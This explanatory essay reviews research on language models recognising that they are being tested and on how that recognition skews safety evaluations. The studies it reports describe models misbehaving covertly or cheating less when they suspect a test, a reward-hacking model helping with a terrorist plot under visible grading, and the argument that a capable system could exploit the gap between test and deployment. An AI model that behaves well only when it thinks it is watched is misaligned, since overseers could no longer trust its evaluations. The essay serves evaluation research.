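A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. In the 32,000 runs on six models described in *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, the prompt's framing predicted changes in refusals more reliably than anything the models wrote about being tested.

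To learn whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that recognition while keeping the task the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, did this in a study of covert misbehaviour. Apollo's head, Hobbhahn (2025), says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that models misbehaved covertly more often when awareness of being tested was removed from their reasoning, and less often when it was added. Training against covert behaviour had also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising tests.

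The Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that inhibiting one of the model's internal representations of being tested moderately increased its misaligned behaviour in automated audits. Altering a model's internal activity can disrupt it in other ways, so Anthropic also tried random changes. These had much smaller effects, as did changes to other representations related to evaluation. With the representation inhibited, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than an unaltered Claude Opus 4.5 but less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ranking the models by their results without this change might have placed Opus 4.6 too high.

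A simpler experiment is to tell the model in the prompt that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

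In all these experiments, signs of a test made models behave better, so test results would overstate how well they behave in deployment. Hsu and Arnesen found the reverse when they compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real coding sessions. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

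What the models inferred about the test's purpose seems to explain much of this gap. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, an inference that might lead them to distrust a genuine warning. These figures alone don't establish a cause, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it. The line that peralice added also hinted at a purpose, which may be why it had such a large effect.

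The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so some of the gap may come from an ordinary difference in difficulty. According to OpenAI, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in use. The test could therefore help rank models even though it gave the wrong rates.

Other results suggest that the supposed purpose of a test matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning treated the situation as a test of ability rather than a test of safety. In an experiment at Anthropic, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot but could be made to help when the prompt said that its work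 would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

An evaluator therefore can't assume that a test makes a system look better than it is. If she knows the direction of the test's effect, she can treat the result as a minimum for the pass rate in use when the test makes the system behave worse, and as a maximum when it makes the system behave better. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little or no information about the direction or size of the effect on Mythos 5.2. When both are unknown, the range of possible pass rates can be wide. Suppose a model behaved acceptably in 99% of its audit transcripts, and recognising the test shaped its choices in 43% of them. Without that recognition, the share of acceptable transcripts could have been anywhere from 56% to 100%.

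### Whether a safe test can stand in for dangerous use

Some alignment researchers think more realistic tests can't fully solve the problem. A test of an untrusted system has to prevent it from doing serious harm, but a useful deployment has to let it affect the world, which usually gives it some ability to cause harm. They call this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift. If harm is possible only in deployment, no test includes the situations that matter most, and a capable system may be able to use the difference to work out which setting it is in.

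This also weakens the earlier calculation about overlooked tests, which assumed that an assistant that mistook a test for real use would fail as often in the test as it does with customers. If the assistant would fail seriously only where it could do real damage, 1,000 safe tests provide no evidence about that fault, even if the assistant recognises none of them as tests.

Measures of awareness have the same weakness. To check that a probe or a search of written reasoning works, researchers need to compare its results with behaviour in deployment, and a new model hasn't been deployed yet. They could build a mock deployment and see whether the model can tell it from a test, but the mock deployment also has to be safe. If the model couldn't tell them apart, and researchers could show that a real deployment is even harder to tell from a test, they would have some reason for confidence. But showing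 this requires knowing how hard it is to tell a real deployment from a test, which is what they wanted to find out.

The argument is strongest for very capable systems that have a reason to hide something. Other researchers doubt that current models are so good at noticing tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open-weight models almost never mentioned being tested in scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour by agents. Removing instructions that ask a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. Igor Ivanov, who has built tests meant to be indistinguishable from real use, doesn't mind if models always suspect they are being tested. This does little harm to the inference as long as they are equally suspicious in real use.

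Ivanov's point is sound, but in figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, models conclude that they are being tested much more often in tests than in real use. The results for open-weight models are also hard to apply to the newest commercial models, which are more capable and sometimes recognise tests without stating it. Doubts about the effect on behaviour seem better founded, since recognising a test often changes behaviour little and can make a model do worse.

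A company can also introduce the more dangerous powers gradually, first letting the assistant draft messages, then send them, and only later delete files. Each stage provides results from real use before the next one begins. The evaluator still has to infer how the assistant will use a power it has never had, but a smaller step adds fewer opportunities for harm.

Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that this weakens the evidence from tests. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company therefore intends to maintain parallel lines of argument. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise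 the evaluation. Declining to give an overall verdict is reasonable, but the results may still be worth publishing, because they can rule out faults that a model would show even when it recognises a test.
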